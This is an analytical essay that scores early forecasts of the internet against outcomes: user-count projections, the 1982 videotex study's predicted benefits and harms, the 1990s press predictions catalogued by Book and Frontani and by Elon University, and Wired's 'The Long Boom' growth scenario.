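# How early forecasts of the internet's benefits and harms turned out, and what they teach about forecasting technology risk

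## The claim and how it can be tested

Researchers working for the US Defense Department built the internet's first ancestor in the late 1960s, and people have been publicly predicting how computer networks would affect work, politics and private life for about as long. Some expected better-informed citizens, cheaper goods and closer communities, while others expected surveillance, fraud and isolation. Since about 2016, many commentators have said that the early forecasters got the internet's benefits right and missed its harms.

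Rick Webb, who had believed in the internet's promise since the 1990s, made a version of this case against himself in a late 2017 essay, "My Internet Mea Culpa". In the passages that UnHerd (2018) reprinted, Webb recalled believing that the world would be better if everyone had a voice, and concluded that "we were all wrong". He had not expected to have to explain to American children why racism and fascism are bad. Gizmodo's *Tech Nerds Who Predicted an Internet Utopia Are Sorry* says that "our digital prophets certainly left that bit out". The software developer Simon Willison (2017) endorsed the essay and wrote of negative effects that "us internet utopians failed to predict". Rushkoff (2019), who wrote cheerful books about digital culture in the 1990s, asked in *Was Humanity Simply Not Ready for the Internet?* whether he deserved some of the blame, and answered "Maybe". Some of the internet's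 builders have made similar remarks. Deighton and Kornfeld (2022) quote Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, as saying that it "failed instead of served humanity". Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic rules, told The Independent that security was "not at the top of the list" at the beginning.

These confessions combine two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the optimists gave little thought to harm, and their own testimony is decent evidence for it. The second is that forecasters as a whole gave little thought to harm. An optimist's regret is poor evidence for that, because other people may have been issuing warnings that the optimist did not read. Tim Hwang, a self-described former optimist, remembers such people. In MIT Technology Review's *The four ways that ex-internet idealists explain where it all went wrong* (2018), he describes the debates of the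 2000s as a long quarrel between optimists and pessimists. In his account, the pessimists argued that the internet served surveillance and control and strengthened governments, giant corporations and the occasional mob.

The part of the claim about benefits is just as open to doubt. Webb complained partly that the promised utopia never came, and Gizmodo's writer called the hopes of the 1990s "pretty laughable now". Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, holds roughly the opposite of the popular view about technology in general. He writes in a post about artificial intelligence on The Technium that "it is always easier to imagine harms rather than benefits". If that is correct, the internet is an odd exception that needs explaining.

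### The dates

To understand a prediction about the internet, readers need to know what the network was like when the prediction was made. ARPANET, which the Defense Department's research agency set up in 1969, connected four universities at first and had 213 sites by 1981, according to Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet*, an Elon University study. Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on top of the internet, in 1989 while working at the physics laboratory CERN, according to Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun*.

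The general public came online after 1993, when a team at the University of Illinois that included Marc Andreessen, an undergraduate, released Mosaic, a browser that displayed pictures and that people without technical training could use. In 1995 the US government stopped funding the internet, judging that commercial investment could sustain it. Investors then bid up the shares of internet companies until the dot-com crash began in 2000, when less than 7 percent of the world's population was online. Facebook opened in 2004 and Twitter in 2006. Apple's App Store followed in 2008, a year after the first iPhone. The technology writer John Patrick counted 552 applications in the store when it opened.

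Someone who predicted online community in 1994 was thinking of message boards and email lists. The social media feeds and smartphones behind most of today's complaints came a decade or more later.

### What counts as getting it right

A prediction can be right about the direction of change and wrong about nearly everything else. "More people will go online" was correct from the day ARPANET opened, but it didn't help anyone decide how many cables to lay. The size and date of a change are harder to predict than its direction, and the way it comes about is hardest.

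Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab, predicted in 1995 that people would program software agents to search the web and assemble a personal newspaper. Quartz counts this among the predictions that held up, since social media feeds now select items for billions of people. But the companies that run the feeds, rather than the readers, write the rules of selection, and they earn their money from readers' attention. Negroponte was right that software would select what people read but wrong about who would control the selection, and much of the later argument about feeds is about that control.

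A forecast here means a statement about the future that is specific enough to check, ideally with a size, a date or a probability, while a prediction is any statement about the future, however vague. (Book and Frontani reserve "forecast" for statements based on some kind of modelling.) For each harm, the test checks how specifically people predicted it and whether it happened.

| What forecasters wrote beforehand | The harm arrived | It did not arrive, or was far smaller |
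|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it was unlikely | Miss | Nothing to record |
| The harm, with no likelihood, size or date | Harm named only | False alarm, though a vague one |
| The harm, with a likelihood, size or date | Harm forecast | False alarm |

Most of the difficulty comes from the middle row. Thousands of people wrote about the internet in the 1990s, so somebody will have mentioned almost anything. A sentence from 1994 that names a later harm shows that the harm was imaginable, but readers at the time had no reason to single out that sentence unless it also gave a likelihood, size or date. The same standard should apply to benefits. A critic who gives credit for "the internet will transform education" but not for "privacy will suffer" will find the popular claim confirmed every time.

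### Hindsight, base rates and scores

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told the war had a particular ending rated that ending likelier than people who were told nothing about how it ended. The bias makes old warnings about the internet look more precise than they were, and it makes the optimists look more foolish. Forecasters also exploit it. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that those with poor records often pick out a few predictions that "vaguely sounded similar" to something accurate and use them to promote new predictions.

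One defence against choosing only the memorable quotations is to collect predictions by a rule before looking at how they turned out. Researchers call this retrospective technology assessment. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, did it for the telephone in 1983, with 186 predictions covering 65 years. Book and Frontani copied the procedure for the internet. They searched a news archive for "Internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast", added *Wired* and Negroponte's book *Being Digital*, and collected 244 statements, mostly from 1993 to 1995. For each they recorded who made it, what field it concerned, and whether it described a use of the internet, a change in society or both. Independent coders agreed 89 to 100 percent of the time. The collection covers only what editors chose to print, and Book and Frontani did not try to judge whether the predictions were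 right.

A base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, gives a forecast a benchmark to beat. Adoption speed shows both why base rates are useful and how they can mislead. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, compared how long earlier inventions took to reach 50 million users. Radio took 38 years, the personal computer 16 and television 13. A forecaster who relied on those cases in 1993 would have expected the internet to need until at least 2006. The report found that it took four years. But the report counted from the internet's opening to the general public, while it counted from when radio first existed. Counting from the start of ARPANET in 1969 gives about 28 years for the internet, which is within the range of the earlier cases. The base rate depends on which events the forecaster treats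 as comparable, and the data can't settle that choice.

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored with a rule that Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose that in 1995 someone had put 80 percent on at least 300 million internet users by the end of 2000, and 40 percent on at least one billion. The official count for 2000 was about 400 million, so the first event happened and the second did not. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, and the average is 0.10. That is better than the 0.25 this imaginary forecaster would have scored by saying 50 percent to everything.

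Hardly any real forecasters of the period can be scored this way, because hardly any gave a probability. Margherio and colleagues reported that some experts believed one billion people "may be connected to the Internet by 2005". "May" could mean 5 percent or 60 percent, and the Brier score depends heavily on which. If one billion people were connected by then, the score would be 0.90 for a forecast of 5 percent and 0.16 for 60 percent. If they were not, the scores would be 0.0025 and 0.36.

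Other predictions give a date but don't clearly define the outcome. Book and Frontani quote an engineer, Bob Smith, who wrote in 1993 that violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be a permanent feature of the cultural landscape by 2015. It is unclear what event would have proved him wrong. Book and Frontani concluded that the wording of most statements in their collection made them "impossible to measure".

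### How many people would be online

Forecasts of the number of internet users are the best ones to test numerically, because several people gave a figure and a date, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, kept count. Cerf told the *Boston Globe* in 1992 that the United States would have 100 million users by the end of the decade, with tens of millions more abroad. By 1994 he was forecasting 300 million worldwide, and in 1995 he predicted "at least 300 million" by 2000, according to Elon University's database of early predictions. Negroponte's figure in *Being Digital* was much higher: "My guess is that 1 billion people will be connected by the year 2000."

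The same database contains three more forecasts. Charles Swett, an analyst at the Defense Department, reported projections in 1994 that about 100 million people would have access by 2000. Alan Meckler, a publisher, agreed in 1995 with talk of 700 million or more by 2000. The consulting firm Forrester Research forecast in 1995 that the world would have 34.9 million users by 1998. The journalist Evan Schwartz later listed that forecast among the five worst predictions of the internet age.

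The UN's Human Development Report, as summarized by the trade union federation IndustriALL, put the number of internet users worldwide at more than 143 million in mid-1998. For 2000, ITU's *MDG*, a review of progress toward the UN's Millennium Development Goals, gives just under 400 million, and ITU's *ICT Facts & Figures* (2015) gives 400 million, or 6.5 percent of the world's population. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported 965 million for 2005.

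| Forecast | Figure and date | Official count | Forecast as share of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swett, 1994 | 100 million by 2000 | about 400 million | 25% |
| Cerf, 1994 and 1995 | 300 million by 2000 | about 400 million | 75% |
| Meckler, 1995 | 700 million or more by 2000 | about 400 million | 175% |
| Negroponte, 1995 | 1 billion by 2000 | about 400 million | 250% |
| Forrester, 1995 | 34.9 million by 1998 | 143 million | 24% |
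| Commerce Department, 1998 | "may" be 1 billion by 2005 | 965 million | 104% |

Cerf came closest of those who made forecasts for 2000, though his accuracy depends on whether "by 2000" means the start or the end of that year. ITU's *Challenges to the Network* (1999) estimated 190 million users in July 1999. A straight line from there to the count for the end of 2000 gives roughly 260 million at the end of 1999. Cerf's "at least 300 million" was therefore a little high for the start of 2000 but correct for the end. His 1992 forecast was reasonably close for the United States but far too low for the rest of the world. He expected 100 million American users, and almost half of Americans, or about 130 million people, were online by 2000. That leaves about 270 million users elsewhere, where he had expected tens of millions.

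Negroponte's forecast of a billion users came true about five years late, a serious error for a company building capacity in 1997 but a trivial one for a historian. Forrester's forecast was too low whichever date it referred to. Margherio and colleagues put the number of users above 100 million at the end of 1997, and *The Instant Medium*, a slide from Hong Kong's privacy regulator (PCPD), gives an ITU estimate of 150 million for January 1999. Schwartz complained that forecasters had "consistently underestimated" the internet's speed, and that low figures let companies think they could safely wait. That complaint fits Forrester and Swett but not Negroponte and Meckler, and a list of worst predictions that includes only the low ones is a small example of hindsight bias.

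Part of the spread came from disagreement about how many people already used the internet. Swett put the number in 1994 at about 20 million. John Quarterman, who surveyed the network, estimated about 3 million by counting 3.5 users for each active machine. If the number doubled every year, as Cerf assumed in 1995 that it might, 20 million users would become 1.28 billion by 2000, while 3 million would become 192 million. Forecasters who agreed about growth could therefore differ by a factor of nearly seven. Even Forrester's figure of 34.9 million implies rapid growth from Quarterman's base, about 85 percent a year.

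The official counts are also uncertain. ITU News' *World Indicators* (2002) explains that some national figures came from counts of subscribers and others from multiplying the number of host computers by an estimated factor, as Quarterman did. Countries also differed on how recently someone had to have gone online, and at what age, to count as a user. Commercial estimates for the start of 2000 ranged from about 304 million to about 490 million users. In the early 2000s, according to IT World Canada's *Father of Internet offers forecast*, Cerf was using a figure of 573 million for January 2001, far above ITU's. An error of a quarter, like Cerf's for 2000, is therefore within the uncertainty of the count, but the errors that Negroponte and Forrester made are too large to be explained by it.

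Starting from that high figure, Cerf forecast 2.2 billion users by the end of the decade. Our World in Data gives 1.99 billion for 2010, so the forecast was about 10% too high. This accuracy did not extend to related questions. In the 1995 statement that included the 300 million figure, Cerf guessed that IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, might reach half the network in 1999, but IPv6 was still in development when Cerf made the 2.2 billion forecast.

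Forecasts of how people would get online were less accurate than forecasts of how many would. Margherio and colleagues expected many Americans to soon reach the internet through their televisions. According to Patrick, China alone had 829 million internet users by the end of 2018, and 98.6 percent of them went online with a smartphone.

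## A 1982 study of electronic services in the home

In 1998 the Commerce Department expected many Americans to soon reach the internet through their televisions. Nearly everyone in the field had already thought in the early 1980s that the television would be the screen for online services, as Carlson (2000) recalled in *Cloudy Crystal Balls*. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, hired the Institute for the Future, a California think tank, to study how such services would affect American life. The study cost $226,000, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982). Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues (1982) published the results in a 314-page book, *Teletext and videotex in the United States*.

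The team's job was technology assessment, which means looking for a technology's side effects before it spreads. As examples of side effects, they cited television, whose makers wanted to entertain a mass audience and never planned for its effects on children, and the car, which had changed even the design of hospital emergency rooms. So at least one well-funded team was looking for harms eleven years before the Mosaic browser was released.

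Teletext, the simpler of the two systems in the title, was one-way. A broadcaster sent pages of text in a repeating cycle, using spare lines of the ordinary television signal. The viewer keyed in a page number, and a decoder attached to the set displayed that page when it next came round. Each extra page lengthened the cycle and the wait, so a teletext service offered only about 150 pages, according to Lockhart's 1983 master's thesis, *The Advertiser's Place in the Evolution of Videotex*.

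Videotex was two-way. The customer's terminal, or an adapted television, connected to a central computer by telephone line or cable. Because the computer sent only the page requested, the database could hold 100,000 pages or more. The customer could also send a message, place an order or pay a bill. But Lockhart estimated that someone with a numeric keypad might have to answer 15 menu questions, and spend over a minute, to reach one piece of information.

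Tydeman and colleagues also used "videotex" more loosely, for any system that brings electronic information into the home, including CompuServe and The Source, which served people with computers.

### The 40 percent estimate

The study's main estimate was that 40 percent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to a New York Times story reproduced in HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an email discussion list. *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* (Walton, 1982), in Education Week, instead reported that close to 40 percent of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s. The study may contain both estimates, or one reporter may have confused the two systems. The Times version fits better with a passage quoted in Pew Research Center's 2014 look back at the study, which says that in 1998 the service may not be in every home but "is probably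 in a neighbor's home".

If the internet counts as videotex, the estimate was very good. The Census Bureau report *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger 2001) found that someone used the internet at home in 18.0 percent of households in 1997, 26.2 percent in December 1998 and 41.5 percent in August 2000. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 35 percent at the end of 1999. The 1982 forecast was either a few points high or almost exactly right, depending on whether the century ended in 1999 or 2000. Forrester's 1995 forecast for 1998 was too low by a factor of four.

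The forecast's accuracy was partly luck, because home use more than doubled in three years. The forecast looked far too high in 1997 and would have looked far too low a few years after 2000. If videotex means the services that companies were building in 1982, the estimate failed completely. Newspaper groups launched the two biggest American ones, Knight-Ridder's Viewtron in 1983 and Times Mirror's Gateway in 1984, and both ended in 1986 (Poynter, 2011). Carlson writes that videotex had all but died out by 1987.

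Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982) reported the study's even bolder forecast that two-way cable television would grow from 60,000 homes in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, or about 75 percent a year. A publisher who started a videotex service because of such forecasts would have lost the investment, even though the 40 percent figure looks good now.

### The predicted benefits

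Tydeman and colleagues imagined an American household in 1998 whose members would use the service to send messages, look things up, shop, monitor the house from a distance and do some basic computing. This list held up well. HeraldNet reported from the census survey that, among adults with internet access at home in August 2000, 88 percent used it for email, 64 percent to search for information, 53 percent for news, weather or sports, and 40 percent to shop or pay bills. But the study's list didn't give the share of people who would do each activity, so only total failure could have contradicted it.

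The more detailed predictions did less well:

- **Working from home.** The study expected programmers, data analysts and other producers of information to do much more of their work at home, outside the eight-to-five day. Kevin Kelly, grading the study about thirty years later in The Technium's *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*, found that this was true for some people but "clearly not the norm". It can't have been the norm in 1998 either.
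- **Shopping.** People did start to buy from home. The study also had shoppers controlling manufacturing directly, with factories making each item to order, and home computers that reordered two rolls of paper towels every week. Pew still listed the automatic orders among the misses in 2014.
- **Banking.** Home banking "could" make branches much less important and produce national "super banks". Pew counted this as a success. As a description of later banking it is fair, but "could" gives a scorer nothing to work with.
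- **Music and video on demand.** Pew counted this as correct too, but as of 2014. Most households in 1998 were still buying discs and tapes.
- **Schooling.** Families would choose their children's electronic lessons, and school would matter less to how children made friends. In 2000 the school was still ahead of the home as a place to use a computer. Newburger found that about 80 percent of school-age children used one at school and 67 percent had one at home.
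- **Grandparents.** The elderly might earn money through electronic work and so become "more desirable to have around", which could bring back the extended family. Only 13 percent of people aged 65 or over used the internet at home in 2000.

The study's political predictions were the worst. In its forecast, citizens would vote in regular electronic referenda on routine questions where nearly every home had a terminal. Videotex "might" also end the two-party system, as networks of voters put together their own slates of candidates, perhaps hundreds of them. Neither had happened by 1998, and neither has happened since. Others shared the hope for electronic voting. Zacks and Harris (1971), in *The Instant Referendum*, had proposed voting on city council business by two-way cable, and the University of Florida course syllabus that Carlson found promised instant referenda by 2000.

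A bank can decide on its own to put its accounts online, but referenda on routine matters would need legislators to give up some of their power, and hundreds of slates would need different election laws. The technology made both changes easier, but difficulty of communication was never the main obstacle to them.

### The predicted harms

The study's harms all appear in a scenario set in 1998, which dates them in one sense. The table lists them as named only, because a scenario describes one possible future without an estimate of its likelihood.

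| Harm | How the study put it | What happened | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data about residents leaves the home | It "will" | It arrived, at great scale | Harm named only, though firmly |
| Manipulation for political or economic gain | A new danger | It arrived | Harm named only |
| News tailored to each reader, with no need for variety or objectivity | Part of the 1998 scenario | It arrived, mostly after 1998 | Harm named only |
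| Weaker ties with traditional peers | Ties "may break down" | Hard to measure | No clear score |
| Unequal access | An issue that would grow | It arrived, and the Census Bureau measured it | Harm named only |
| Work spilling into home life | "Difficult issues", including working hours | It arrived for people who worked at home | Harm named only |

None of the six harms is a clear false alarm. Nearly all of the study's clear failures are among its hopes, the opposite of what the popular claim would lead one to expect. But the study describes the harms more vaguely than the hopes, which makes them harder to get wrong. A forecast of two rolls of paper towels a week can be checked, while almost any outcome would have fit a "danger of manipulation".

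The warning about data deserves the most credit because it came with a reason. The connection that brings information into a home also sends out a record of what the occupants ask for. Tydeman and colleagues did not say who would buy such records or what the buyers would do with them.

The study's passage on tailored news was nearly as sharp. It argued that once a service can build a bulletin from only the topics a household reads, it loses the incentive to cover anything else. Legal scholars and others later based theories of online division on similar reasoning. The prediction about peers was weaker. The study expected people to form groups around interests and skills rather than age and social class, but said only that this may harm older ties.

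Unequal access is the one harm with good data. In August 2000, 14.3 percent of families with incomes under $15,000 had home internet access, compared with 79.0 percent of those with $75,000 or more. Lauren Weinstein, who worked on teletext, had raised the problem within days of the study's release, in the same issue of HUMAN-NETS Digest that carried the Times story. Weinstein pointed out that if 40 percent of homes had the service, most would not, and society would divide between people who could afford it and people who couldn't.

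### Why the uses were right and the machine was wrong

The uses the study forecast did not depend on any particular machine. People already wrote letters, paid bills, followed the news and bought things, and any two-way link between a home and a computer would let them do so from home. Working examples also existed already. CompuServe and The Source were in business, the British Post Office ran a videotex service called Prestel, and the cable company Warner Amex ran a two-way system called Qube in Columbus, Ohio. Forecasting what people would do online in 1998 therefore largely meant assuming that many would want the services a few were already trying.

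Forecasting the machine meant guessing which of several systems would win, and high costs worked against all of them. Lockhart described a standoff in which manufacturers wanted a mass market before cutting prices, households wanted lower prices before subscribing, and advertisers wanted subscribers before paying for anything. Lockhart surveyed advertisers who had tried videotex and found that they wanted it in more than 20 percent of homes. Tydeman and colleagues had called advertising the "key driving force" behind the speed of adoption, so the standoff affected the part of the forecast on which the rest depended.

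Weinstein predicted much of this, arguing that advertisers needed more room and better displays than a screen of text allowed, that families would not tie up their only telephone line, and that most trials had given the service away and so showed little about what people would pay. These objections were right about videotex. In the longer run, Weinstein was wrong to think that advertising could not support online services, since it pays for much of the web.

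The standoff ended when households bought the equipment for other reasons. Newburger reports that 8.2 percent of homes had a computer in 1984 and 36.6 percent did in 1997. Only about half of the homes with computers had someone using the internet in 1997, but by August 2000 more than four in five did. Those families could try the internet without buying a terminal.

Kelly thinks the study missed "the main event of the 1990s", communication among many people at once. He interprets two-way communication in the study as traffic between a customer and a large company such as Disney. His criticism, based on the Times summary, is a little harsh, since the study included messaging and predicted that people with shared interests would find one another. But he is right that it described a system in which an operator supplied the content and customers chose from it. The students on the University of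 Florida course assumed the same kind of system in 1983. None of their term papers, which Carlson found in a file cabinet, mentioned the internet, and very few mentioned email.

ARPANET had fewer than 300 host computers in 1982, but there was already an example on it, because Weinstein's critique of the study went out on a mailing list whose readers wrote its contents. The omission probably also affected the list of harms. Someone who pictures customers dealing with a company will think of what the company might do with their data, but is less likely to think of customers deceiving or harassing each other. Neither the Times story nor Walton's article mentions customers harming each other, though the 314-page book probably covered more than they did.

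### The warning about privacy and control

Tydeman and colleagues wrote that society would have to deal with privacy and control soon if it wanted to "maximize its benefits and minimize its threats". They gave no deadline. According to Walton, they expected the outcome to depend largely on the regulatory climate of the day.

Lockhart reported in 1983 that Warner Amex had written an 11-point privacy code for Qube and that Cox, another cable company, had adopted a similar one. He thought both codes did too little to deter misuse. Wisconsin went further with a cable privacy law that let injured customers sue and set fines of up to $50,000 for a first offence and $100,000 for later ones. Other states were following.

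Lockhart nevertheless thought privacy might soon stop being an issue, because companies needed subscribers and would take care not to frighten them. He also expected privacy laws to leave advertisers and other businesses with so little information about users that they would have to learn by trial and error what people wanted.

These protections covered cable companies and their subscribers. The firms that ran websites a decade later had signed none of the codes, and the cable television law did not cover them. The study's mistake about the technology had little effect on its list of uses, but it mattered a great deal for privacy protections, because legislators and companies wrote rules for the systems that existed at the time. Campaigners had to make the case for privacy again in the 1990s, when different companies were operating on a different network.

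## Predictions in newspapers and Wired, 1993 to 1997

In the 1990s, newspapers and magazines gave internet enthusiasts far more space than they gave the campaigners who had taken up privacy again. The 244 statements that Book and Frontani collected in 2002 give a rough idea of the difference. Most came from *The New York Times* and *Wired*, a magazine about digital culture founded in 1993. The rest came from *Newsweek*, *Time*, several other newspapers and Negroponte's *Being Digital*.

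### Uses, consequences and ideas

Book and Frontani sorted the statements into four types, which they took from Pool's study of the telephone:

- Type A: people will use the internet in a certain way.
- Type B: people will use it in a certain way, and society will change in a certain way as a result.
- Type C: wide use of the internet will change society in a certain way.
- Type D: anything else.

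The types matter for harms because a type A prediction can describe a use without its consequences. Adam Curry, a former MTV host, told *Wired* in 1994 that a virtual record company would send music straight to customers' stereos. He didn't have to say what would happen to record shops or musicians' incomes. Richard Sclove, who ran a policy research center in Massachusetts, went further and predicted that shopping by computer would close more family stores in traditional downtowns. Book and Frontani found that internet predictions leaned more towards uses, and less towards changes in society, than telephone predictions had, though the differences were not significant.

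Book and Frontani also found that the internet's forecasters wrote more about the exchange of ideas than Pool's telephone forecasters, who had written mostly about economics. They thought the internet forecasters' hopes resembled those for the printing press more than those for a modern machine. Two of the people they quoted most were John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded a group to defend freedom online, and Esther Dyson, a technology analyst. Both wrote about reaching the truth through free exchange of text.

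Book and Frontani decided not to judge the predictions but did not quite keep to that decision. They conclude that "the successful predictions far outweigh what is absent" and state flatly that the journalists who had doubted the internet were wrong, with no tally to support either claim. Their introduction also gives a reason for caution about famous forecasters, citing research in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts to predict whether a technology would succeed.

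### Counting the warnings

The study's appendix prints 242 statements under topic headings. A count of the entries gives these totals:

| Headings in the appendix | Entries | Share of 242 |
|---|---|---|
| E-commerce, economics, economy, banking and electronic money | 38 | 16% |
| General predictions | 30 | 12% |
| Education | 18 | 7% |
| Privacy (2), security (5), spam (4) and censorship (2) | 13 | 5% |

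The first three rows outnumber the last by 86 to 13. This is weaker support than it looks for the popular claim that forecasters missed the harms, because a heading shows what a statement was about and not whether its author was hopeful. The entries on electronic money include a warning by the journalist Steven Levy that everything people do "could be recorded forever". The general predictions include a worst case from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, in which networks foster addiction to "electronic narcotics". A reader who checks every entry will find about 20 more that name some harm, from gambling at home to a wider gap between rich and poor, which brings the total to roughly 30, or one in eight. The total is approximate because it depends on what counts as a harm and because the appendix prints about ten statements twice.

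The choice of publications also had a large effect. About three in five entries come from *Wired*, whose editor, Louis Rossetto, hired experts to write about other experts and often about themselves. Book and Frontani acknowledge that people with a stake in the technology made the overwhelming majority of the predictions. Negroponte alone supplied 18 entries, more than the entries on privacy, security, spam and censorship combined.

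Warnings mostly reached the press after something had gone wrong. Seven of the 13 entries come from two stories that the reporter Peter Lewis published in May 1994, a few weeks after two Arizona lawyers posted an advertisement to thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards. In one of the stories, Tony Rutkowski, the director of the Internet Society, said that widespread spam would "destroy the Network". Spam did become widespread, but the network survived. Neil Guy, a Usenet user in Canada, predicted more accurately that the abuse would grow as fast as the medium and that operators would install controls that would prevent a collapse.

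None of the 13 warnings gives a date, though some of the entries about benefits do. Dave Chalk, an industry expert, expected 5 percent of retail purchases to be online by the end of the decade, and another contributor expected almost all public libraries to offer free internet access within ten years. Because the warnings are undated, they belong under "harm named only", or under "false alarm" where the forecaster exaggerated the result, as Rutkowski did.

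The appendix probably misdates one warning about internet shares. Under the heading "Economy", an economist named Sinai warns that frenzied trading may produce a bubble in these shares, "ending in a crash". The appendix dates this to *Time* of October 4, 1995, but that day was a Wednesday, and *Time* dated its issues on Mondays. October 4 was a Monday in 1999, which also fits Sinai's remark that the internet had already been holding down inflation. The warning probably came about five months before the crash rather than five years, which would make it a less remarkable forecast. If so, the six other entries from the same article also date from 1999, outside the period of the study.

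Writing in 2002, Book and Frontani also found no forecast of the US Postal Service's financial crisis, the boom in parcel delivery, or pop-up advertisements. They thought it significant that only one entry dealt with internet service providers, because companies such as AOL had become gatekeepers for most Americans. AOL lost that position long ago, and a reader today would hardly count the gap as a serious miss.

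The count shows that readers of *Wired* and the big newspapers were likely to come across many hopeful predictions and an occasional warning, but it can't show that few people foresaw harm. Janna Anderson, an Elon University professor, names Neil Postman, Paul Virilio, Sven Birkerts, Kirkpatrick Sale and Clifford Stoll as leaders of the public opposition to the early internet. Only Stoll appears in the appendix, and in his entries there, from *Newsweek*, he mainly doubts that online shopping and news will ever amount to much. Critics who expect a technology to fail are making the opposite prediction from those who expect it to succeed and do damage, and the first kind was easier to find in this sample.

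### The larger database

Anderson led a second, much bigger collection in 2003, with 65 undergraduates doing much of the searching. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. The team spent a month choosing 200 "Internet personalities", then eight months looking for their names in books, periodicals and search engines. It recorded any prediction it found, whoever had made it, but the search still started from people who were already well known. According to Elon University, the statements come from nearly 500 publications, and Bill Gates and Negroponte are slightly overrepresented because they wrote whole books of predictions.

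The database has plenty of harms in it. Elon University's *The Top 20 Edgy/Incisive Internet Quotes of 1990-1995* includes these:

- Postman, a media critic, wrote in 1990 that people's defences against a glut of information had already broken down.
- Peter Huber, a lawyer, wrote in 1992 that satellite positioning and a cheap transmitter would let customers track migratory birds, parolees or a teenage daughter who had borrowed the car.
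- Alvin Toffler, a futurist, advised readers in 1993 to think about "the very, very smart hacker sitting in Tehran". In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians with attacks on American banks.
- Tom Maddox, a novelist, warned in 1994 that most of humanity would live and die without the network, and without adequate food or medical care either.

William Mitchell, an architect at MIT, warned in 1994 that "telemolesters will lurk," a line quoted in Elon University's *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995*. The same year, the computer scientist Alan Kay said that people have no natural defences against media, any more than against sugar or alcohol.

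Most of these harms arrived, but nearly all of the warnings lack a date, a size or a likelihood. Huber's is the most useful, because he explained who would buy the product and why. Elon University's database also contains clear false alarms, such as the prediction in a *From the Ether* column that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996.

Stoll complained in 1995 of "damned little critical discussion" of an online world. Anderson (2005) concluded almost the opposite in *Imagining the Internet*, a book that draws on the database. She wrote that the public had never before debated a new medium so thoroughly, although most voices favoured it. Both could be right, because the criticism in Anderson's material is spread over hundreds of publications, and a magazine reader in 1995 would have seen little of it.

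The database does not class its predictions as accurate or inaccurate, because in 2003 it was too early to judge most of them. WRAL TechWire's *What happens when one holds a mirror to how humanity communicates?* (2012) reported that the project's researchers had found most predictions "prescient and quite accurate". It said that few were mistaken and that some that still seemed unlikely "may yet evolve". This verdict adds little, because no prediction can be wrong if those that haven't come true are counted as pending.

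### "The Long Boom"

*Wired*'s most famous prediction came out in July 1997, after both collections end. The cover promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment", and the article, "The Long Boom", told the history of 1980 to 2020 as if looking back from the future. Peter Schwartz, a futurist who advised companies on planning for several possible futures, wrote it with Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine. The nettime mailing list preserved a copy.

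Schwartz and Leyden expected five waves of technology (personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy) to combine with free trade and raise growth everywhere. They called the result "not a prediction, but a scenario", but it reads like a prediction in places. They wrote that the rise of Asia "simply can't be stopped" and put dates on dozens of events.

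They also wrote that growth "could eventually double the world's economy every dozen years", which requires growth of about 5.9 percent a year (2^(1/12) − 1). Their timeline put world growth at 4 percent in 1996 and 6 percent by 2005, and American growth at around 4 percent from about 2000. The actual figures below are rounded from official statistics.

| | "The Long Boom" | Actual, 1997 to 2022 |
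|---|---|---|
| World growth per year | 5.9% | 3% to 3.5% |
| World economy after 25 years | 4.2 times its size in 1997 | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
| US growth per year | about 4% | about 2.3% |
| US economy after 25 years | 2.7 times its size in 1997 | about 1.8 times |

The lower world figure converts national economies at market exchange rates. The higher one adjusts for local prices, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. On either measure, the world economy grew a little over half as fast as the scenario required. Allowing for the timeline's slower start barely changes this comparison, because growth that rose from 4 to 6 percent by 2005 and stayed there would still have made the world economy about four times as large.

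For a few years the scenario looked accurate. The US economy grew by more than 4 percent in every year from 1997 to 2000, and world growth, adjusted for local prices, was about 5 percent a year from 2004 to 2007, before the financial crisis. Between 2001 and 2022 the US economy grew by more than 4 percent only in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic.

Schwartz and Leyden noted in their article that world growth had averaged 3 percent from the 1970s to the early 1990s. A forecast that growth would continue at that rate would have been almost exactly right, and better than the one they made. Their 1999 book version, written with the lawyer and entrepreneur Joel Hyatt, kept the high figures. Knowledge at Wharton, which found the vision compelling and achievable, reported that it depended on sustained growth of 4 to 6 percent.

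Some critics objected at the time. On nettime, a contributor called valis (1998) wrote that "we just don't buy it", and Publishers Weekly's review of *The Long Boom* compared the book's optimism with that of *Dow 36,000*, a notoriously bullish book about the stock market.

The other predictions with dates had mixed results. Schwartz and Leyden expected a chip with a billion transistors around 2010, and Intel had one by 2006. They expected scientists to finish mapping the human genome in 2001, but that took until 2003. They expected China's economy to match America's by 2020, and by then it was already larger when adjusted for local prices. But they also expected Taiwan to join China in about 2005, Americans to vote for president from home in 2008, most new cars to run on hydrogen by 2020, and 11 billion people to watch a landing on Mars that year. The world had fewer than 8 billion people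 in 2020, and nobody had landed on Mars.

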